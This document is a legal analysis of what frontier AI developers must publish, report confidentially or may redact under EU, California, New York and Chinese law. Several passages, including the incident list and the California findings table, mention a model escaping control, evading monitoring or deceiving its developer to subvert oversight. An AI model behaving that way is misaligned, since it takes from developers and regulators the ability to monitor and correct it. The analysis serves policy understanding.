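# What frontier AI developers must publish and what may stay confidential under EU, California, New York and Chinese law

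## Which findings do these laws cover, and when do two laws conflict?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or computer attacks. For several years each company decided alone how much of what it learned to reveal. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and China now limit that choice, and they differ mostly in who receives the information. California requires large developers to publish some of their safety results, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. In the EU, developers give most of the material confidentially to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. China requires a filing with its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and most of each filing stays unpublished. A developer that sells one model worldwide may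 have to make several of these disclosures about the same facts.

For example, a developer might test a new model a month before release and learn that it can guide a biology graduate through a difficult step in making a biological weapon. Whom must the developer tell?

Whether California and New York law covers a finding depends partly on how serious it is. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve something on a list that includes expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026),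 which rewrote that state's RAISE Act, uses the same definition. It is unclear whether guidance through one step counts as expert-level help, and both definitions exclude information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form.

But even if the results are not bad, a large developer has to publish a summary at release of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its own published safety framework, including their results. That summary would cover the weapons test if the test was part of the framework. The duty arguably does not apply to a test that the developer ran outside the framework.

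In the EU, the same result belongs in the account of the model's risks sent to the AI Office. In China, it matters only if the developer offers a service to the public there. Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a company that helps foreign firms enter the Chinese market, lists what the safety assessment behind a filing typically covers. The list includes unlawful and harmful outputs, discrimination, privacy and hallucination, but has no separate heading for weapons.

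A finding here is anything a developer or an outside tester learns about a model's dangerous capabilities, its behaviour, the strength of its safeguards or an incident involving it. Whether a finding is public can depend as much on the kind of finding as on the country, so even within California, one finding about a model can be public while another about the same model is confidential. For example, an unreleased model might get round the company's monitoring while staff are using it. If the developer assesses the resulting catastrophic risk, it sends a confidential summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, and that summary is exempt from the state's public records law.

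### Who might learn of a finding

Four audiences matter, including the public and regulators. The public, which includes competitors and anyone who wants to build a weapon, usually learns of a finding from the developer's website. The regulators are the Office of Emergency Services in California, the AI Office in the EU, the CAC in China, and a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, which is called DIGIT according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

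Business customers who build products on the model also have reason to want the finding, since they may pass the danger on to their users. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, requires developers to give these customers documentation that helps them understand the model's capabilities and limitations, according to European Commission guidance. Neither state law gives business customers anything beyond what the public gets.

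Other governments tend to hear from the first regulator rather than the developer. California may pass incident reports to the US federal government, and New York may pass them to "other governmental entities", which the bill does not define. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission and EU member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality.

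### Publishing, reporting and withholding

A law can require a developer to publish a finding, report it in confidence or withhold it, or it can permit the developer to withhold it. Permission can be explicit, as when California and New York let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, or implicit, when no rule requires disclosure. Outsiders see no difference between permission and a duty to withhold until a second country requires the developer to disclose the finding. A developer with a duty to withhold then cannot obey both laws.

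Most combinations of two countries' laws are harmless. With the weapons test as the finding:

- One country requires a public summary and another requires a confidential report. The developer writes two documents.
- One requires a public summary and another lets the developer stay silent. The developer publishes, and readers in the second country can open the same web page.
- One requires a report to its regulator and another requires nothing. One government knows more than the other.
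- One requires a confidential report and another forbids publication. The developer tells the regulator and keeps the result off its website.
- One requires publication and another forbids it. Whatever the developer does, it breaks a law.

Two laws conflict directly only when one requires a disclosure that the other forbids the same developer to make. Other pairs of requirements add work or change who receives the information. Reporting deadlines, for example, add work. California and New York both require reports of "critical safety incidents", four kinds of event that include a loss of control over a model causing death or injury. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York will allow 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier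 AI Developers* treats this as a significant difference. It is significant for a compliance team, but a developer that reports to both states within 72 hours satisfies both laws.

The list assumes that a ban on publishing a finding still allows a confidential report. If a law banned giving the finding to any foreign body, even a duty to report it confidentially to a foreign regulator would conflict with that ban, as a duty to publish would. One therefore has to check for conflicts separately for each audience.

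It also matters whom a secrecy rule binds. The opening of the AI Act's confidentiality article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain in that work. On its face, this duty does not stop a developer from publishing in California a weapons test result that officials in Brussels must keep confidential.

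An exception in one law can also prevent a conflict with another. California and New York both permit redactions necessary "to comply with any federal or state law", so a developer bound by an American secrecy rule can redact the information it covers and still comply with the state's disclosure law. Neither bill mentions foreign law in that clause.

### Which developers fall under which laws

In the EU, California and New York, a developer's duties depend largely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most capable and so carries "systemic risk", which makes it subject to the Act's safety duties. California and New York set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and call a model above it a frontier model. Any developer of a frontier model must publish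 some basic facts at release and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must publish risk assessments.

China sets no such threshold for compute or revenue. The rules that Sabio describes apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, and those able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must go through the security procedures. By 30 June 2026 the CAC had counted 988 filed services and 598 registered applications. Registration is a lighter procedure for products that call an already filed model.

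The EU threshold is lower, so any model above the state threshold will also be above the EU one. The EU count may also be higher for the same model, because it includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless those data are publicly accessible. Unlike the state laws, EU law lets a developer rebut the presumption with evidence that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and it lets the Commission designate a smaller model as having systemic risk.

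The EU rules apply once a developer places a model on the Union market, even if its headquarters are outside the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists access through an API, a download or a cloud service as ways of doing this. A free open-source release can also qualify. New York's law will apply to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. California's act has no matching clause, so it is less clear how far it applies to a developer with no business there.

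The laws also apply to different companies in the supply chain. In California and New York, the duties fall on whoever trained the model, and DWT notes that firms that only use, host or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers. In China, the duties fall on whoever provides the service. If a Chinese company downloads an American open-weight model and runs a public chatbot on it, the Chinese company has to file. According to Sabio, a company that fine-tunes the model's weights has to file too. In the EU, as a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

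Applied to some typical developers, these tests give the following results (New York's column describes the position from 2027):

| Developer | EU safety duties | California | New York | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US company, model above 10^26, revenue above $500 million, no service in China | Yes | Full duties | Full duties | No |
| US start-up, model above 10^26, revenue below $500 million, no service in China | Yes | Basic duties | Basic duties | No |
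| Chinese company, model between 10^25 and 10^26, offered to the public at home and in the EU | Yes | No | No | Filing |
| Chinese company, model above 10^26, revenue above $500 million, offered to the public at home, in the EU and in both states | Yes | Full duties | Full duties | Filing |
| Company that only builds a public app for China on a model already filed there | No | No | No | Usually registration |

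The start-up could get the same weapons-related result as a far richer rival and have to give the AI Office the same account of it, but neither California nor New York would require the start-up to publish a summary.

Placing real companies in the table is harder because developers seldom publish their training compute. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the large developers that must register with New York by 1 January 2027. Both also sell in California and the EU, and neither offers its models to the public in mainland China, so they belong in the first row, under three regimes. American companies can enter the Chinese system. In July 2026 the CAC announced a filing for Apple Intelligence as an on-device service. Apple would fall under all four regimes only if it had also trained a model above the 10^26 threshold. Entering the Chinese system is difficult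 for a developer whose model runs abroad. A product that calls an unfiled overseas model generally cannot use the lighter registration, and a full filing may need extensive technical evidence from the model's owner.

Chinese developers can offer models abroad more easily than foreign developers can offer them in China. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, are among Sabio's examples of filed services, and all of them offer models to users abroad. Each falls under the EU's safety duties as well as China's filing rules once it places a model trained with more than 10^25 operations on the EU market. If such a developer also passes 10^26 operations and serves California and New York, it falls under all four regimes. The companies most likely to face all four are therefore probably Chinese, even though the two state laws were developed around American laboratories.

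### When the laws took effect

A model can also be temporarily exempt from a law because of when it went on the market. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission treats every version a provider derives from one large pre-training run as the same model. A version released today under a new name can therefore still fall within the grace period.

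New York's governor signed both the original RAISE Act and the amendment that adopted California's thresholds, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Federal law could still override both states' laws. As of late November 2026, however, the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

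| Law | Adopted | Took or takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China: Interim Measures for generative AI services | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
| EU: AI Act | June 2024 | In force 1 August 2024; duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California: Senate Bill 53 | 29 September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

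## What do California and New York make developers publish, and what may they redact?

New York copied most of California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), often word for word, so the two laws are mostly the same. SB 53 requires two kinds of document. Large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk across their models. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model. Almost all findings appear in the transparency report, and only large developers have to include them.

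### The framework

California requires a large developer to write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The law lists ten subjects the framework must cover. Four concern testing: the thresholds at which the developer would treat a capability as potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it applies in response, its use of outside assessors, and how it uses the results when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The other six are the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), responses to critical safety incidents, internal governance, the use of national and international standards, the procedure for updating the framework, and the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model evades oversight.

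California does not set the thresholds. SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature's staff analysis for the Assembly's vote that September. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

A framework therefore contains methods and promises rather than findings. It still affects which findings become public, because a developer with a narrow framework has fewer assessments to summarise in its transparency report. The framework also has to explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. The act never defines "substantially modified", so a developer that reads the phrase generously could ship several upgrades under one report. (The Attorney General could still ask a court to apply the statutory phrase rather than the developer's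 version of it.)

Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, such as relaxing a threshold, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days after the change.

### The transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the types of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The basic report doesn't have to include test results, so a start-up with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations could learn from its own tests that the model gives real help with a nerve agent and leave that out.

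A large developer has to add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model under its framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to fulfil the framework for that model

The act sets no length, format or level of detail for these summaries, and it does not require test protocols, raw scores, transcripts or the evaluators' own reports. Industry lobbying may have contributed to this. Three trade groups, CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed the bill unless the Legislature amended it further, but they welcomed late changes to the level of detail in the framework and to the summaries in transparency reports.

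The act doesn't say how much a summary of "the results" must contain. The California Legislature's analysis describes the report as covering whether the model reached any of the developer's risk thresholds, which seems a sensible minimum. Suppose a large developer tested whether its model could help with biological weapons and found that it had crossed the threshold. If the developer wrote only that it had "completed all planned assessments", it would have left out the result. It could probably omit which step the model helped with, how many testers took part and how much faster they worked.

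Developers also don't have to disclose much about outside evaluators. A developer could write that an external firm ran two of its five cyberattack tests and not name the firm. But if those tests were part of the assessment under the framework, the summary must still include their results.

A developer may put all of this in a larger document, such as a system card or model card. The act names both of these technical documents, which companies were already publishing alongside their models. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote to legislators that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. It argued that they should be compulsory because developers of increasingly powerful models might otherwise have growing incentives to disclose less to compete.

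The developer must publish the report before or when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation, so a testing institute can work on a model before the developer publishes anything. A release to a few paying customers counts as deployment because the definition has no exception for restricted access. A developer doesn't have to publish a report for a model it keeps inside the company.

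### What a developer may redact

Section 22757.12(f) lets a developer redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law.

The act does not define "trade secrets." The term usually covers information that is not generally known, is valuable for that reason, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer's testing methods easily qualify, because the prompts and extra training that draw out a model's full abilities cost money to develop and would help a rival. It is harder to argue that a bad result qualifies. A finding that a model can help make a pathogen would embarrass its developer, but embarrassment alone does not give the information the kind of value a trade secret needs. Some results might still qualify, such as one that reveals which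 training method produced a sudden jump in ability.

This ground for redaction also covers only the developer's own secrets. An outside evaluator's confidential test questions belong to the evaluator, so the developer would need a different reason to redact them, such as a law against disclosing someone else's trade secrets.

The cybersecurity ground is likewise limited to the developer's own security. A developer can use it to redact details of how its framework protects unreleased weights, since those details would help a thief. But if a test shows the model breaking into another company's widely used product, publishing the flaw would endanger that product's users rather than the developer, so the developer would have to rely on the public safety ground to redact it.

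Public safety is the most important ground for redacting dangerous-capability findings. In the weapons example from the previous section, it clearly covers the difficult step and the model's instructions for completing it. The case for redacting the fact that the model can help is weaker. A developer could argue that this news would steer attackers towards its model, but the same argument would apply to almost any serious result about weapons. If it were generally accepted, developers would only have to publish reassuring results, which the Legislature seems unlikely to have intended when it required a summary of results.

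The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, the expert group whose recommendations SB 53 implements, made a similar distinction. In its view, developers can publish general details about a model's risks without undermining security, especially where other models have already demonstrated the same risks, but details of specific vulnerabilities need more care, including advance notice to those who can fix them. The trade groups quoted this passage against the bill to argue for less disclosure. This approach is hardest to apply to a capability that no earlier model has shown, because even a general statement would give attackers new information.

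Developers may redact information on national security grounds only to protect the security of the United States. The developer decides, at least at first, whether publication would harm that security, and does not need a federal agency to agree.

The act has a stronger exemption for federal contracts, separate from its redaction clause. If the act "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body, the contract prevails. For example, if a defence agency commissions tests of a model and its contract forbids the company to reveal that they took place, the company can arguably leave them out of its transparency report without giving the explanation required for a redaction.

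The last ground, compliance with federal or state law, covers rules such as those on classified information or personal data. Foreign law and confidentiality agreements with evaluators or customers are not grounds for redaction. To withhold information covered by such an agreement, a developer must rely on a trade secret, a security reason, or a federal or state law that applies to the same information.

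### Redacting and leaving out

When a developer redacts a document, the published version must describe the character of what the developer removed and justify the removal, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". The developer does not need prior approval and does not have to send the original to the state. It must keep the unredacted information for five years, so the evidence should still exist if the Attorney General later sues.

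The trade groups objected to making developers justify redactions, but the Legislature kept the requirement. The groups argued that it would be more effective to exempt from disclosure anything that included trade secrets, cybersecurity information or other confidential material.

Large developers can often avoid redacting because they only have to publish summaries. A developer that never puts the details of a weapons test into its system card has removed nothing from the card, so on the natural reading it does not have to describe or justify what is missing, or keep the details for five years. Readers cannot tell whether the card's sentence about biological weapons is based on three days of testing or six months. The Attorney General might argue that cutting a full internal report down to a short public one is itself a redaction, but that argument would be weak because the act asks for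 a summary.

The redaction clause probably matters more for the framework. A large developer must address all ten subjects in the framework, so it cannot skip the security of its model weights. It can describe that security in general terms, or describe it fully and redact parts.

The clause applies only when a developer "publishes documents". A developer can use it to keep a required item from the public as a trade secret, but not to omit one from its confidential reports to the Office of Emergency Services, although those reports can be short.

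### False and misleading statements

SB 53 also limits what developers may say voluntarily. Frontier developers, whatever their revenue, may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

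As written, the ban covers blog posts, interviews and letters to senators as well as the documents that the act requires. It also covers statements about unreleased models. It does not oblige anyone to speak, so the start-up with the nerve agent result can stay silent, but the start-up cannot announce that its model poses no chemical weapons risk.

For a large developer, the ban on misleading statements partly limits what a summary can leave out. A system card that describes two reassuring biology tests and omits an alarming one could mislead readers about the risk even if every sentence is accurate. Leaving out the number of testers would seldom mislead them. So a developer can omit many details, but has much less freedom to omit a fact that would change a reader's view of how dangerous the model is.

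### What goes only to the Office of Emergency Services

Developers often use their most capable models internally before anyone outside can. Large developers confidentially send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from this internal use. They do so every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule that they communicate in writing.

An earlier draft made these assessments public. According to the California Legislature's analysis, late amendments removed them from the public disclosure requirements and had developers send confidential summaries to the office instead. The Legislature's stated reason for secrecy was that releasing the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The trade groups still objected, calling the quarterly schedule unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign adversaries might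 obtain the summaries. The act requires the office to take all necessary precautions to limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

It is not entirely clear whether a developer that starts selling a model its staff have been using must publish its assessment of the risks from internal use. The transparency report must summarise assessments of catastrophic risk "from the frontier model" under the framework, and the framework must cover internal use. Read literally, this could include the internal-use assessment. The amendment suggests that legislators meant to keep that assessment confidential, and a developer would probably win that argument. But if a single test of whether the model can evade oversight informed decisions about both internal use and release, the developer would find it hard to keep the result out of the public summary.

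The office also receives reports of critical safety incidents. The four types are:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

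Only the deception category can apply before any harm has occurred. This was at least partly deliberate, since late amendments narrowed some categories to events that actually result in harm. As a result, if a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model's weights, SB 53 would not require the developer to report it until someone was hurt.

The developer must file the report within 15 days of discovering the incident. The report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. A developer that learns more may file an amended report, which seems to address much of the trade groups' complaint that developers may not know all the facts within 15 days. If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority,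 such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

Members of the public can also report incidents, through the same online portal that developers use. The portal is on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page and also accepts the internal-use summaries. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

The table applies California's rules to some possible findings. "Nothing" means that SB 53 does not require the developer to publish or report that finding, although other laws might.

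| Finding | What the developer must publish | What it must send to the state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A large developer's test under its framework shows that a model it is about to release can help with a biological weapon | A summary of the test and its result, by release | Nothing |
| The same result feeds into an assessment of risk from a model that only staff use | Nothing | A summary, normally within the quarterly cycle |
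| A developer with revenue below $500 million gets the same result before release | Nothing about the result | Nothing |
| Thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt | Nothing | Nothing |
| Thieves alter a model's weights and someone is injured as a result | Nothing | An incident report within 15 days |
| During ordinary work, a model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Nothing | An incident report within 15 days |
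| A model does the same in a test designed to provoke it, which a large developer ran under its framework before release | A summary of the test and its result, by release | Nothing |

In the two deception rows, disclosure depends on where the behaviour appears. Developers publish deception that they find in a deliberate test but report it confidentially when it happens by accident in their own offices, although the accident is arguably more worrying.

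### How confidential are the reports?

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and competitors cannot use that law to obtain them. The exemption applies to records the state holds and does not stop a developer from publishing its own report.

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. Few companies have trained models above 10^26 operations, so readers could perhaps guess from a general description which one had an incident. The act does not include the internal-use summaries in this report, so the state has no scheduled way to publish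 them, even in aggregate.

The state can also learn of a finding from a developer's employees. A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy, including a confidentiality agreement, to stop certain employees from giving information to the Attorney General, a federal authority or colleagues with the authority to act on it. The rule protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act.

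The protection does not cover telling a newspaper. The Legislature removed contractors from it before passing the bill, so it probably excludes most external testers. Employees' reports to the state are also exempt from the Public Records Act. From 2027, the Attorney General must summarise these reports each year, again in anonymised form.

### Penalties in California

The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a banned statement, and failing to report an incident or follow the developer's own framework. Late amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million.

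A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold that makes a developer "large", and the companies at the frontier earn far more than that. The trade groups still called the penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. The act does not explain how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a misleading sentence that appears in ten documents is one violation or ten.

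These penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the act sets no civil penalty for those that don't.

Detecting violations may be a bigger problem than the size of the fine. An earlier draft required independent audits starting in 2030, but the Legislature dropped that requirement. Without audits, the state would learn about an important result missing from a summary mainly through an employee, an outside tester who found the same thing, or documents it obtained in an investigation.

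### Which New York text applies?

Senate Bill 8828 repealed and replaced the original article of New York's RAISE Act, so it is easy to look up the wrong version. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025, she had already agreed with the Legislature to change it. In her signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she promised published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours and a new office to receive them. Assembly Bill 9449 has the same text as Senate Bill 8828, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026).

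Summaries of the original are still online, and they describe different duties. In the version JD Supra summarises, large developers had to record specific tests and their results, and send copies of published safety documents to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. They could redact these documents to protect employee or customer privacy, or to prevent the release of "confidential information". According to National Law Review, the original list of incidents included the theft or escape of model weights and the unauthorised use of a model.

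The current text from the New York State Senate lists the same four incident types as California's law, and it likewise counts theft of or tampering with the weights only when injury results. It allows redactions on the same grounds, in nearly identical words, and also requires developers to explain each redaction and keep the unredacted information for five years. Developers' biggest loss from the original version is probably the ability to redact information merely because they treat it as confidential.

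### What New York does differently

New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each of the ten subjects, while California requires only a description of how the developer approaches them. No court has yet had to decide how much detail New York requires. A developer that wants to publish one framework for both states would be wise to write it to New York's standard.

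New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports can start before the developer has finished investigating, because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start it. New York has the same 24-hour rule as California for imminent danger to life. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), which draws on the regulator's official page, a 24-hour warning to the police does not replace the 72-hour report to the state. California's text is less explicit about whether a developer that gives the warning must also file the ordinary report.

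The larger difference is that New York's regulator, DIGIT, can write rules to implement the act and may consider requiring more reporting or publication to further safety and transparency. The act's examples include information following a critical safety incident and the delivery of frameworks to the office. A type of finding that New York leaves unpublished in January 2027 could therefore become public later without a new statute. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53, where its rule-making concerns equivalent federal standards.

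There was no sign of such a rule by late November 2026. National Law Review's compliance guide from that month mentions guidance from the Department of Financial Services but no regulations. Under the guidance, large developers file their internal-use summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, so the summaries for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April. A developer needs the office's agreement to use another schedule, whereas in California it can choose a reasonable one itself.

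Infobae reports that a new state research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review companies' published frameworks and will independently evaluate advanced AI systems. The act does not specify whether the centre may see what a developer has redacted.

New York's exemption from its public records law appears to cite the wrong section. It covers incident reports and "a report of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use" under section 1421, but the duty to send internal-use summaries is in section 1422. Someone who wanted the summaries could argue that the exemption does not cover them. The argument would probably fail, because section 1422 itself requires a way of submitting them "confidentially" and there would be little point in exempting a type of report that no section requires.

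The New York act has no equivalent to California's exemption for conflicting federal contracts or its whistleblower protections. A developer whose federal contract requires secrecy would have to rely on New York's redaction grounds, such as national security, and explain the redaction as far as that concern allowed. Employees may have whistleblower protection under other New York laws. The New York act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state that are doing academic research on AI models. SB 53 has no such exemption (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026).

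Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. It lists the company's names, addresses, contact people and major owners. Major owners are those who hold at least 5% of a privately held company, or did in the previous five years, and those who hold at least 50% of a publicly traded one. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model's ownership changes, and they share the cost of running the scheme.

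The statement contains no safety findings, but the office must publish a list of the developers that have filed. Being on the list reveals that a company has at least started a training run above the 10^26 threshold, even if it keeps its training compute secret. The act does not require the office to publish the ownership details, but it forbids publication only of the contact information, so it is unclear whether the rest of the statement is confidential.

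The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, these penalties apply only to large developers, they cover much the same failures, and only the Attorney General can sue. The Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review. DIGIT can separately penalize a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it.

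DIGIT's annual reports are due from 1 January 2028, a year after the duties begin. Like California's, they will contain anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. They will also include any other information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, subject to the same protections for trade secrets and security. That wording could let the office publish general lessons from the internal-use summaries, which California's rules for its annual report do not clearly allow.

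## What does the EU require, and whom does its confidentiality rule bind?

The EU's AI Act makes developers record more about their models than California or New York does, but most of that record goes to regulators. The Act itself requires a model developer to publish only one document, a summary of the training data. Any EU duty to publish safety results comes from the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 and is conditional.

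### The duties in the Act itself

Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model. The developer must keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. It has to send this only if the AI Office or a national authority asks for it.

Companies that want to build on the model get separate documentation. Developers that have signed the Code promise to supply it within 14 days unless they have a legitimate reason for delay, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Code recommends publishing documentation but doesn't require it. An annex to the Act lists the documentation's minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, architecture and training data but not the results of dangerous-capability tests. A company that builds a chemistry tutor on a model could argue that the general duty to explain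 capabilities and limitations covers the model's ability to help with nerve agents, but the developer could answer that the annex requires nothing so specific.

The public training-data summary follows a Commission template, which Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* describes. The summary covers the data used to train the model, so a developer can complete it without mentioning safety tests.

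Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks. According to the text on Mishcon de Reya's site, Article 55 specifies a recipient only for incident reports. Under the Act alone, an alarming test result might therefore not reach the AI Office unless the Office asks for it.

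| Duty in the Act | Who receives the information |
| --- | --- |
| Technical documentation, including evaluation results (Article 53) | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model (Article 53) | Those companies |
| Summary of training data (Article 53) | Everyone |
| Notice that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold (Article 52) | The Commission |
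| Evaluation, risk mitigation and cybersecurity (Article 55) | Nobody automatically |
| Serious-incident reports (Article 55) | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |

The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The list shows which models the EU counts among the most capable but, like New York's list of registered developers, contains no safety findings. The duty to publish it is subject to trade secret protection, so a developer still training an unannounced model could ask the Commission to leave that model off for now.

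### What a Model Report contains

Signatories of the Code go well beyond the Act's minimum requirements. The rules relevant to findings are in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and the other experts who led its drafting. The chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

These signatories write two main documents. The first is a Framework much like the one California requires, covering risk thresholds, safeguards and responsibilities across all of the company's models. It also has to estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached so far. The second is the Model Report, which covers one model and contains most of the findings. It includes:

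- the developer's reasons for considering the model's systemic risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- all evaluation results relevant to those risks, with the tasks, the scoring, the methods used to draw out the model's full abilities, and comparisons with human performance where they apply
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks
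- the safeguards and their limitations, and the measures that protect the model from theft
- available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers
- a high-level account of how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months, and how its future models may differ

For the biological weapons test in the first section, a large developer in California could write a paragraph that gives only the result. In the EU, a signatory gives the AI Office the result, the questions, the marking scheme and a random selection of the model's answers. Random selection makes it harder for a developer to show only the more harmless answers. The developer must also include any transcripts that matter for understanding a risk.

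A signatory supplies outside evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluators keep control over publication of their findings. A confidentiality agreement could therefore keep an evaluator's report out of the Model Report, but the developer would still have to report the relevant results itself.

A Model Report would also be valuable to competitors. Besides the six-month plans, the Code's examples of what the AI Office may need to know about include new scaling laws (how performance improves with, say, more computing power or data), more efficient architectures and better methods of distributed training. Developers would be much less willing to write this down if they expected the Office to publish it, which is probably the best practical argument for confidentiality.

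### When the AI Office gets the report, and what the developer may remove

The Office sees the Framework first. A signatory must finalise it at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, and no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that the model meets the threshold. It must then give the Office access within five business days.

The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report without delay and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must explain why the signatory accepted the risks and describe any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it can leave out the detailed evaluation results. In the weapons example, customers could therefore use the model for three weeks before the Office saw the transcripts.

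Signatories update the report when something materially undermines their reasons for accepting the risks, such as a new tool that makes the model more capable or a serious near miss. If they changed the model deliberately, they must finish the update before releasing the change. They also send an update on each of their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

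All of this depends on a model reaching the market. Large developers in California send the state regular summaries of the risks from models that only their own staff use, but the Code has no direct equivalent. The AI Office may learn something about such a model from the Framework and the six-month plans, and may learn that it exists from the Act's threshold notice, but the developer doesn't have to submit a Model Report until it releases the model.

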